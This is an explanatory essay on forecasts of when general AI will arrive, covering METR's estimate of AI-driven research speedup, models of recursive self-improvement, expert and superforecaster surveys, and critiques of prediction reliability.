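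Anthropic's published estimates had been lower. Mowshowitz reports that the system card released with Claude Opus 5.5 about six weeks earlier put the speedup at 1.5 or more. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz acknowledges that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a jump at Mythos Preview.

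According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledges several weaknesses in its estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

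Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports.

The finding matters for Anthropic's own rules. The company has set a threshold at which AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one, and said in August that its models had not reached it, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. METR's central estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, and Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

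The process can speed up without being able to sustain itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models this question with elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by 1 percent. Whether progress accelerates depends on the product of the elasticities around each feedback loop.

Suppose a 10 percent improvement in AI raises research output by 5 percent, and that extra output makes the next AI 4 percent better. The elasticities are 0.5 and 0.8, and their product is 0.4. The next round adds 1.6 percent, and the gains keep shrinking until they total about 17 percent. If the product were above 1, each round would add more than the one before. By Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation, today's loops are too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

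*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar threshold by comparing the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress becomes harder. Progress can be rapid below the threshold, and AI research can cross it before anyone sees an acceleration. METR's finding therefore does not show whether the feedback loop is self-sustaining.

General AI could arrive early even without such a loop. If research stayed twice as fast, ten years of work would take five. Karpathy's October 2025 estimate of about a decade would then point to around 2030, unless he had already allowed for help from AI. But METR measured the doubling in speed at one company and on well-specified tasks, and the remaining problems may be of a different kind.

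### From research tasks to general ability

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities from broad ones, because AI could improve at the tests used in AI research without improving at other valuable work. Reinforcement learning makes this a real possibility because it works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choices such as which research direction to pursue.

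METR's November update included tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models from a year ago were clearly below it. The AI Futures Project also cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, the ability to pick promising ideas, though on tasks that had checkable answers.

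METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports similar exponential trends outside software, in areas such as self-driving and computer use, but with very different time horizons. The data were often less robust than in the original study. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If every area improves at the same rate, one with a tenth of the leading horizon is about 13 months behind when horizons double every four months, and 23 months behind when they double every seven. An area with a thousandth of it would need more than three years to reach the current leading horizon, even at the faster rate. General AI has to cover the lagging areas too, so extrapolating from the leading horizon gives too early a date.

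Those who expect general AI soon can answer that automated researchers would also work on the areas where progress is slow. The whole case probably depends on this. AI would not need to be general to start that process, but it would need to be good at research whose success is hard to check, and the evidence for that is still weak. McCandlish summarizes METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

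### The dates and how they have moved

In December 2025, Hassabis predicted general AI in five to ten years, or about 2030 to 2035. In May 2026 he suggested around 2030 or possibly sooner, and by October he was saying 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide. He grew more confident partly because of agents that carry out multi-step tasks.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September. He suggested that people may later date the creation of general AI to about that time, and perhaps to that model. OpenAI did not formally claim this in its launch materials. Its charter defines general AI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and Brockman did not measure the model against that standard in his remark. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI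 also aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028. Such a system might still fall short of the charter's definition.

These speakers have a commercial interest in predicting early dates, which can attract investors and customers. Anthropic invited METR in while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. A company that cared only about sales would have little reason to ask for limits on its own products, although warning that a product is powerful also advertises it. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but it depends on the companies for access, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

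The AI Futures Project sells no AI models and explains its forecasts in more detail. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group moved its dates slightly earlier again in its August update.

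The method it now favors extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI doubles coding speed today, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If AI now speeds up coding by only 4 percent, which he treats as roughly the lowest plausible figure, the growth takes about 44 months and the date moves to spring 2030. The date depends less on today's speedup than on whether the gain keeps doubling every five months, a rate based partly on surveys of Anthropic's employees.

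The group also compares events with *AI 2027*, the scenario of very fast progress that it published in 2025. It judges that progress has run at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. The Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75 percent of that pace, or in early 2028 at 60 percent.

All these forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically possible, with no government intervention to slow it. They also concern the Automated Coder, an earlier milestone than general AI, which the group defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. One member of the group, Brendan Halstead, thought the model's probabilities for the Automated Coder were too confident and reduced them to 60 percent by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035, which leaves a one-in-five chance that it is more than eight years away.

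## The case that nobody can date it

Some writers think that people who say general AI is decades away and people who say it is years away are both guessing. In their view, someone can know a great deal about AI without knowing when general AI will arrive. They cite old predictions, which disagree widely, and the way researchers seem to judge how far away a technology is.

### Ninety-five predictions

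Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined predictions going back to the 1950s. They used a database of 257 statements about AI that two researchers had compiled from the literature for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Ninety-five of the statements gave a date for AI with roughly human cognitive abilities.

Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He used the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range, and the 50 percent year when a forecaster named the year by which AI was 50 percent likely. He counted a whole survey as one prediction, at the median expert's date. Some statements needed a judgment call, since "within thirty years" means 15 years away if he treated it as a range, but 30 if he treated it as a deadline.

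Gaps of fifty years between the experts' dates were common, and when two dates are that far apart, at least one must be wrong by 25 years or more. Armstrong and Sotala had expected the predictions to be poor, because people predicting when general AI will arrive get neither the repeated practice nor the quick feedback that help people develop good judgment.

They also tested two popular theories about why experts do badly. One is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They rejected it because only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The other is that AI always seems to be 15 to 25 years away, which is close enough to make a researcher's work look important but far enough that nobody can prove the researcher wrong for most of a career. This theory did better, as 34 of the 95 predictions put AI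 16 to 25 years ahead.

### An error, and what the forecasts can still tell us

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts gave nearly identical answers, which would suggest that expertise added nothing. But Katja Grace of AI Impacts found a mistake in the analysis. Sotala accepted in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that the finding came from a spreadsheet error and a misunderstanding between the authors about what the data meant. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* notes that the public dataset never divided people into experts and non-experts.

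The finding still appears in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review published by the research organization RAND, with no mention of the error. The researchers disclose that they used language models to draft most of the text, then checked and revised it.

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* reports that people working specifically on general AI gave a median date about two decades earlier than other AI researchers did. The group's *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* offers several explanations. These researchers may be too optimistic about their own projects, optimists may be more likely to enter the subfield, or people close to the work may see something that others have missed. Only the last explanation would be a reason to trust their dates more.

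Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 failed predictions looked much like the rest, and concluded that newer forecasts might share the old mistakes. Another weakness of this comparison is that only predictions with early dates could have failed by 2012. A 1990 prediction that AI would arrive in 2040, for example, could not yet have failed.

AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) accepts that many individual predictions must be wrong by decades, but argues that the combined distribution may still be informative. Combining many forecasts can partly cancel errors on either side of the true date, but not errors that all the forecasters share.

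AI Impacts found two shared errors that were probably large enough to matter, and both make the dates too early. Optimists are more likely to become AI researchers, which could make median dates from the most optimistic groups about two decades too early. People are also more likely to publish early dates than late ones. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes ten people writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, while the others may have no reason to. AI Impacts thought this bias shifted dates by less than a decade.

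An early survey by the AI researcher Donald Michie suggests that the second bias is real. His 63 respondents seem to have expected AI later than the people who made six early public predictions did, according to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports that correcting the dataset reduced it from 95 predictions to 65 and moved the mean predicted date from 2040 to 2046.

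These findings are a reason to move some early public predictions later, but we can't apply the same correction to every forecast. A survey that invites everyone who has published at the main conferences avoids much of the bias, and its respondents can also predict dates that are too late. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that researchers surveyed in 2022 thought AI would not write simple Python code until about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest. AI Impacts concluded that AI forecasts are less reliable than many other kinds, "though still potentially fairly informative".

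### Why a distant technology and a near one can look the same

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI who has long warned about the dangers of AI, makes a more ambitious argument. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There’s No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, tries to explain why even leading researchers can't tell how far away general AI is. His argument has four premises:

1. Researchers who say that general AI is far off are mostly describing their own experience. They don't know how to build it with current tools, their work is difficult, and they see every day how stupid their systems can be.
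2. This experience feels much the same whether the technology is fifty years away or two. Wilbur Wright, for example, thought powered flight was fifty years away two years before he and his brother achieved it.
3. A technology arrives when the people who know most about it work out how to build it. Everyone else knows less and gets even less warning.
4. Tools improve quickly. Yudkowsky estimated that one graduate student could do in a week almost anything that the whole field had been able to do with neural networks five years earlier. The difficulty of today's work therefore says little about how difficult it will be later.

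He concludes that a researcher's sense that general AI is far away is very weak evidence that it is. He also concludes that people can rarely predict such a development confidently more than a year or two ahead.

The title refers to a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it reported it only 10 percent of the time. In five of eight groups of three students, nobody reported it. Yudkowsky thinks people leave when a fire alarm rings because everyone hears it, so nobody will look foolish for reacting. He expects no such alarm for general AI, because people will dispute every sign of it until it exists. The disagreement over how close GPT-6 Astra comes to general AI fits that prediction.

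The argument depends mostly on its second premise. A reader of the essay illustrated that premise with a 20-sided die. Someone who rolls until a 1 comes up expects to need 20 more rolls, and still expects this just before the 1 appears. If general AI had a 5 percent chance of arriving each year, a sensible forecaster could say "about 20 years" for decades without making a mistake. The tendency that Armstrong and Sotala found therefore does not prove bad reasoning. But at those odds, the chance of going sixty years without success is only about 5 percent, so a forecaster who had used them since the 1950s should have begun to doubt them.

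The premise also doesn't need to be exactly true. Suppose we put the chance of general AI within ten years at 30 percent, and then a leading researcher tells us she has no idea how to build it. If she would be just as likely to say this whether it was near or far, the chance stays at 30 percent. If she would say it 95 percent of the time when it was far and 60 percent of the time when it was near, the chance falls to about 21 percent. Her answer is then some evidence that general AI is far off, but not enough to justify confidence that it is decades away.

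Yudkowsky's historical examples are a weaker part of the argument. He chose inventions that arrived soon after experts had called them distant. He admits that people also said "fifty years" when it was true, but a few memorable cases can't show how often such forecasts are right or wrong.

He also describes a conference panel where well-known AI researchers agreed that general AI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered hesitantly. One said that a robot would not put away the dishes without breaking any. The other said that scores on Winograd schemas, which require working out what a pronoun refers to, would not rise from 50 or 60 percent to 80 or 90 percent. Within months, a paper reported scores of up to 70 percent.

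Yudkowsky took the silence as a sign that the panelists had no real model of future progress. He argued that if they knew what would be impossible in ten years, they should have had some easier two-year predictions ready. This goes a little too far, since a doctor can be sure that a newborn won't run a marathon within two years and still be unable to name the easiest thing the child won't do by then. But the panelists' hesitation does suggest that they were less sure about particular abilities than they had sounded about general AI.

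### Measured trends

The main reason to think forecasters can now do better is that they have measurements. Yudkowsky wrote eight years before METR published its time horizons. The people in his examples judged by how hard the problem seemed, whereas a forecaster today can extend a curve and check it against the next model. Sarma and colleagues note that training compute for leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, and that extrapolation has worked reasonably well in neighboring fields, as with Moore's law.

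Trends can also become targets. Moore's law began as an observation about computer chips, but companies came to plan around it because they expected their competitors to keep up. Forecasts of general AI may attract money that helps them come true, although they could lead governments to slow development.

Armstrong and Sotala point out that people are fairly good at predicting "grind", meaning progress that comes from money and steady work, but bad at predicting insight. This is why mathematicians seldom guess when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis. If general AI needs only more of what developers already do, the trends are a good guide. But if it also needs a new idea, such as a way for models to keep learning after training, a curve of past performance doesn't show when someone will have it.

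Even a steady trend doesn't show where general AI lies on the curve. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system better than people in 80 percent of domains could be very close to general AI or very far from it, depending on which domains remain. They rate the trend in compute as a highly robust signal and specific dates as a weak one. These ratings measure how consistent and independent a signal is, not how well it predicts a date.

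Yudkowsky's argument is therefore weaker about particular abilities than it was in 2017, because forecasters now have a reasonable basis for predicting the length of software tasks AI will be able to do next year. His argument remains strong about general AI, because forecasters still don't know which abilities are missing or how hard those will be to develop.

### What follows if nobody knows

80,000 Hours reviewed forecasts from five groups and found none of them especially reliable. Three of the groups used the same definition of general AI, which includes some robotic skills. In February 2026, forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus gave it a 25 percent chance by 2029. A group of superforecasters called Samotsvety gave nearly the same answer in 2023. The third group, 33 superforecasters asked in 2022, gave it a 25 percent chance by 2048. They answered before ChatGPT came out,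 which may explain part of the gap.

The review concludes that expert opinion doesn't settle whether general AI will arrive before 2030. It compares the situation to an aeroplane that 30 percent of experts say will explode and 70 percent say won't. No sensible person would board it just because the experts disagree. The comparison shows why disagreement is a poor excuse for doing nothing, but it doesn't show that general AI is near. It also understates the downsides of caution, since a passenger can take another flight, while slowing AI down would have downsides.

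People on both sides can misuse the unreliability of forecasts, which supports neither a late date nor an early one. Someone who expects a late date may dismiss the early forecasts as guesswork and carry on as if "decades" were the default, while someone who expects an early date may point to the inventors who were caught by surprise and conclude that general AI must be close. If a forecast carries no information, we are left with whatever we had reason to believe before.

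Knowing nothing about the date doesn't determine a probability either. Suppose we assume only that general AI will arrive within a century. One person treats each of the next 100 years as equally likely, which gives a 20 percent chance of arrival within 20 years. Another doesn't know whether to think in years or decades, so she treats arrival in 1 to 10 years as just as likely as arrival in 10 to 100, and spreads the chance within each period evenly on a logarithmic scale. This gives about a 65 percent chance within 20 years. Both are trying to assume as little as possible, but their estimates differ by a factor of about three.

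But neither of them could call general AI "very unlikely" within 20 years, as the 2016 covering letter did, or be confident that it will arrive within five, since their estimates of that chance are 5 and 35 percent. If nobody can predict when general AI will arrive, both kinds of confidence need support from something other than forecasts.

The argument also affects what governments should do while they wait. The council's 2016 plan was to watch for milestones and adjust. Yudkowsky objects that people will argue about every milestone, so a government that waits for a clear one will act too late. He borrows an example from Stuart Russell, who said that if we knew aliens would land in thirty years, we would start preparing now.

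Sarma and colleagues still see a use for milestones if governments choose them in advance and prepare for an early arrival of general AI in the meantime. They suggest that planners reconsider their longer timelines once AI can complete software projects of several weeks by itself or has substantially automated more than half of AI research. The first milestone may be close, since models can reportedly finish some tasks that take a person a working week. Such milestones let a government change its plans without settling on a year, though people could still dispute whether AI had reached them.

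## What experts have said when asked

In 2016 the typical AI expert expected general AI to be decades away, so the White House report was right about the median forecast, but there was no consensus. Every large survey that has asked experts for dates has found wide disagreement, and AI researchers' combined forecast has since shrunk from 45 years away to 18.

### Surveys of AI researchers

People have been asking AI researchers to predict the arrival of general AI since at least the 1970s, when Donald Michie polled computer scientists working in or near the field. Grace and colleagues list nine surveys of AI experts from 2009 to 2019 alone. Most of these can't show how opinion changed, because each defined the AI being predicted differently. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that even a 2019 follow-up to the first AI Impacts survey changed the definition of high-level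 machine intelligence (HLMI).

AI Impacts has asked almost the same questions four times. In 2016 and 2022 it wrote to people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In 2023 it added four more venues and invited about 20,000 researchers, everyone whose contact details it could find. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that it paid respondents, sent many reminders and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views about risk would not dominate the replies. About 15 percent took part.

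The fourth survey dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business site Portfolio (2026) reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

Each respondent gives three points on a curve, such as the years by which HLMI is 10, 50 and 90 percent likely. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's points and then average the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50 percent, not the middle respondent's answer.

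| Survey | When | Who answered | Answers | What had to arrive | 50 percent date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–2013 | AI experts | 170 | Machines that do most professions as well as a typical human | 2040 | 27–28 |
| AI Impacts, first | 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 352 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 45 |
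| AI Impacts, second | June–August 2022 | Authors at two conferences | 738 | Same | 2059 | 37 |
| AI Impacts, third | October 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 | Same | 2047 | 24 |
| AI Impacts, fourth | December 2024 | Authors at six venues | 1,580 | Same | 2042 | 18 |

The number of answers is for the whole survey, but AI Impacts gives many questions to only some respondents, chosen at random. In 2023, the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was based on answers from 1,714 people. For the second survey, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) gave a date of 2059, while later papers give 2060 for the same answers.

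The first row isn't directly comparable with the others because Müller and Bostrom defined the machine more loosely. Reviewers sometimes mix up the two definitions. Sarma and colleagues, for example, describe the 2023 HLMI forecast using Müller and Bostrom's wording, which would lead readers to think that researchers had given 2047 as the date for a much less capable machine.

HLMI has to do more than the general AI in the White House report, so a consistent forecaster should expect the council's general AI to arrive no later than HLMI. By that reasoning, if the dates in the last four rows are read as forecasts of the council's general AI, they are more likely to be too late than too early.

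### How the date moved

The forecast date hardly changed for six years, then moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, by the later papers' figures. The survey's new venues don't explain the shift, since Grace and colleagues found that researchers who published in the four new venues held much the same opinions as those from the original two. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. Among respondents who named years for fixed probabilities, a difference this large would almost never appear if opinion had stayed the same (p = 0.0001).

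ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, as did two widely publicized open letters warning about the risks of AI. Researchers had seen new evidence of what AI could do, but also a year of public excitement about it, and the survey can't show how much each affected their answers.

Respondents in both years also estimated when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. Those dates moved only one year earlier on average, and eleven of them moved later. Part of the reason is that a task people already expect within five years can't move 13 years closer. But the change since 2016 is harder to explain this way, because the dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had also asked about that year had moved later, while the HLMI date had moved earlier. So researchers don't seem to work out the date for general AI by adding up the abilities it would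 need. They may be reporting an overall impression, as Karpathy did.

Most researchers say that progress in their own areas has sped up. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, 60 percent said their area had advanced faster in the second half of their time working in it, and 17 percent said the first half. The answers were similar in 2016, when the combined forecast was still 45 years, so a sense of acceleration doesn't by itself lead people to expect an early date.

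The latest date, 2042, is 16 years away. If "decades" means twenty years or more, people who say in 2026 that AI researchers expect general AI in "at least decades" are repeating an old result. Even 2042 may be out of date, because respondents gave it before METR published its first time horizons and before any of the 2026 models existed. But we don't know how they would answer now, and the answer to AI Impacts' other question, about the automation of all occupations, was still 2098, according to Portfolio.

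### The chance of an early arrival

The White House had less support for its confidence than for its median estimate. Grace and colleagues report that the combined forecast in 2022 gave a 10 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2029. The 2023 forecast gave the same chance by 2027, only four years ahead.

These figures allow a rough check of the claim that general AI was "very unlikely" within 20 years of 2016. Drawing a straight line between the 10 and 50 percent dates gives a chance of about 19 percent by 2036 for the 2022 survey and 28 percent for the 2023 survey. The same method gives about 40 percent for Müller and Bostrom's respondents, who were asked about a machine that would be easier to build. Most people wouldn't call a 19 percent chance likely, but few would call it very unlikely if the event mattered to them.

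Very different sets of answers can produce the same average. If one researcher in ten were certain of HLMI by 2027 and the other nine gave it no chance, the combined figure would be 10 percent. It would also be 10 percent if all ten gave it a one-in-ten chance. Neither case fits a consensus that general AI is decades away. In the first, most researchers would be confident that HLMI was not close, but the minority would be just as confident of the opposite. In the second, the researchers would agree on the odds, but none would be confident either way.

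### How far apart the answers are

Grace and colleagues plotted a random selection of individual forecasts beside the average, and the curves spread across most of the chart. In its summary of the 2023 results, AI Impacts wrote that "individuals disagreed a lot". The average had a narrower margin of error than in 2022, but only because more people had answered. A larger sample makes the estimate of the average more precise without bringing individual forecasts closer together.

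The first survey gives an unusually clear picture of disagreement in the year of the White House report. It asked about an intelligence explosion, the idea that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports how likely respondents thought it that this argument was broadly correct:

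| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 81–100 percent | 12 percent |
| 61–80 percent | 17 percent |
| 41–60 percent | 21 percent |
| 21–40 percent | 24 percent |
| 0–20 percent | 26 percent |

Random answers would put about 20 percent in each row, and the actual shares are not far from that. The question is about what would follow general AI, so the split doesn't measure disagreement about the date. But most forecasts of very fast progress rely on the mechanism it describes, and the experts surveyed in 2016 had no common view of it. In 2022 and 2023 the median answer was "even chance".

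In the first three surveys, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America. Both groups read the same literature and publish at the same conferences, so the difference is hard to attribute to technical knowledge.

Researchers at AI companies also disagree with those at universities. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, including academics and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most described AI agents getting better at coding, then at mathematics, and eventually developing AI themselves. They disagreed about how long this would take and what would follow, and the academics were more skeptical of explosive growth.

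Twenty-five interviews are too few to show how common each view is, but they suggest a gap in the surveys. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts believes its 2024 sample probably contains too few people from the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. More answers from them would probably have made the combined date earlier, but it is less clear whether the date would also have been more accurate, given their commercial stake.

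Experts can also disagree sharply about a well-defined achievement. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that one quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 percent and another quarter at 30 percent. This question has a much clearer test than general AI does, so vague definitions can't be the only source of disagreement.

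Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, sees "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable". She argues in the *FAQ* that they are still informative, because people had often assumed that nobody working in AI was worried about it, and the answers showed that some were. Similarly, a survey may be a poor guide to when general AI will arrive but still be good evidence that experts disagree about the date.

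### Polls that don't ask for a probability

Oren Etzioni's 2016 poll of fellows of the main American AI society shows how one question can make experts look more united than they are. The most popular answer, "more than 25 years", fit someone who saw a 50 percent chance of superintelligence within 26 years and a 10 percent chance within five. It also fit someone who was sure it would take at least a century. The poll would have counted these two people as agreeing, even though the first would have good reason to prepare now and the second might not.

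Russell, who wrote the reply with Dafoe, was himself one of the experts counted in the supposed consensus. The poll had recorded his view of the date, but not what he thought followed from it or how sure he was. AI Impacts' survey of the same year also found a late date, but it asked each respondent for several probabilities, so it could at least distinguish confident answers from uncertain ones.

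People also cite the same society's 2025 poll, in which 76 percent of respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general AI. This is a view about a method and includes no date. The 76 percent could include both someone who thinks developers need one new idea and will find it in three years and someone who thinks they need ten ideas and fifty years. The poll is better evidence against the view that more computing power will be enough than against an early arrival.

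A small poll from October 2026 shows that some researchers hold both of these opinions. The news outlet Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports the results. In the poll, 22.3 percent said that general AI already existed, 24.3 percent expected it within two years, and 19.4 percent expected it in three to five, so 66 percent put it at five years away or less. But 52.4 percent said that general AI needs a fundamental breakthrough. These two groups add up to more than the whole sample, so at least 19 of the 103 people must belong to both.

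The poll is weak evidence about the date. Even if Cybernews had picked its 103 people at random, the 22.3 percent would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and an online poll of this size may attract people with unusual views. Its definition is also looser than HLMI's, which requires every task. In the poll, a system qualifies if it performs "a wide range" of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Some of the difference between "it already exists" and "2042" therefore comes from the definitions, and some may come from the two years of progress between the surveys.

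### Forecasters and mixed panels

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks a broader group. Its experts include economists, policy researchers and industry leaders as well as AI scientists, and superforecasters answer the same questions. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the institute asked both groups about general AI, which it defined as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

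- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The standard is human performance in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labor.

The median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047. Both dates assume that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The institute had first asked how likely this was, and the median answer in both groups was 80 percent.

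The condition makes a large difference. If there is an 80 percent chance that the panel agrees before 2100, and a 50 percent chance that it agrees by 2050 given that it does so before 2100, the overall chance by 2050 is 40 percent. The experts' 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent chance by 2065 become 20 and 60 percent. Without the condition, the 50 percent date would fall in the late 2050s. These estimates are approximate because they come from multiplying medians that may reflect different people's answers.

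LEAP is therefore the best current evidence that experts expect general AI to be decades away. Even so, a 20 percent chance by 2039 is substantial. The question also favors late dates because a majority of the panel has to recognize general AI, and experts may argue for years after a system first meets the definition.

The panel's shorter forecasts may explain why its date is so late. In the same survey, the institute asked about METR's 80 percent time horizon, which then stood at 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, or a doubling about every seven months, but did not expect eight hours until 2030. That would mean a doubling only about every three years after 2026. The median superforecaster expected eight hours by 2028, and the public by 2037. Either the experts expect progress to slow abruptly within months, or many of them answered the two questions without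 comparing their answers. If they did not compare them, the 2050 date deserves less weight, since it is further from anything they can check.

The LEAP superforecasters' answers imply about a 40 percent chance of general AI by 2047, compared with the 25 percent by 2048 that superforecasters gave in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. People with good forecasting records therefore probably expect it sooner than they did in 2022, but how much sooner is hard to say because LEAP's definition, unlike the tournament's, leaves out physical work. Metaculus forecasters, who used the tournament's definition, gave a 25 percent chance by a date almost two decades before 2048, so people with good forecasting records disagree about the timing, as technical experts do.

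LEAP's experts agree more on how much AI will matter. The institute asked them to place AI in 2040 on a scale by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a technology of the decade, electricity a technology of the century and agriculture a technology of the millennium. On average they gave AI a 70 percent chance of reaching at least the level of electricity. Among experts who answered the question twice, nine months apart, the share who thought "technology of the century" the most likely outcome rose from 38 to 53 percent. The median expert thus expects AI to transform society about ten years before the panel's 2050 date for general AI, so even an official who accepts that date has little reason to treat it as the deadline for preparing policy.

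## How the question, the sample and the statistics move the date

In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2042, but others in the survey gave 2098 for an almost identical milestone. A survey date depends most on the wording of the question, but also on the form of the answer, who replies and how statisticians combine the replies.

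### Every task or every occupation

The HLMI question is about every task, and the question on full automation of labor (FAOL) is about every occupation. This table combines the 2024 dates in Portfolio with the earlier ones in Grace and colleagues:

| Survey | HLMI, 10 percent | FAOL, 10 percent | HLMI, 50 percent | FAOL, 50 percent | Gap at 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
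| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | – | – | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The two questions should get nearly the same answer. If anything, the FAOL date should be earlier, because machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. In 2023, AI Impacts randomly assigned 1,714 people to the HLMI question and 774 to the FAOL question, so a difference between the two groups can't plausibly explain the 69-year gap.

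Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the people who answered about tasks were told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so the others may have allowed for a disaster that stops research. This probably accounts for only part of the gap. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalyzed the 2023 answers and put FAOL at 20 percent likely by 2051, when HLMI was more than 50 percent likely. For disruption alone to explain that difference, it would have to keep the machines from existing by 2051 in about three out of five of the cases where they otherwise would.

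The FAOL question also came after respondents had given dates for automating truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about hard cases first may have led them to give later dates. If so, people asked about "every task" may not have considered the hardest ones. One sign of this is that the combined 2023 forecast for solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics was 27 years away, three years later than the forecast for HLMI, even though HLMI includes that task.

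Another possibility is that people picture physical work when they think of an occupation but not when they think of a task, though the occupations they named as the last to be automated don't fit this well. The most common category was computer and mathematical jobs, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77.

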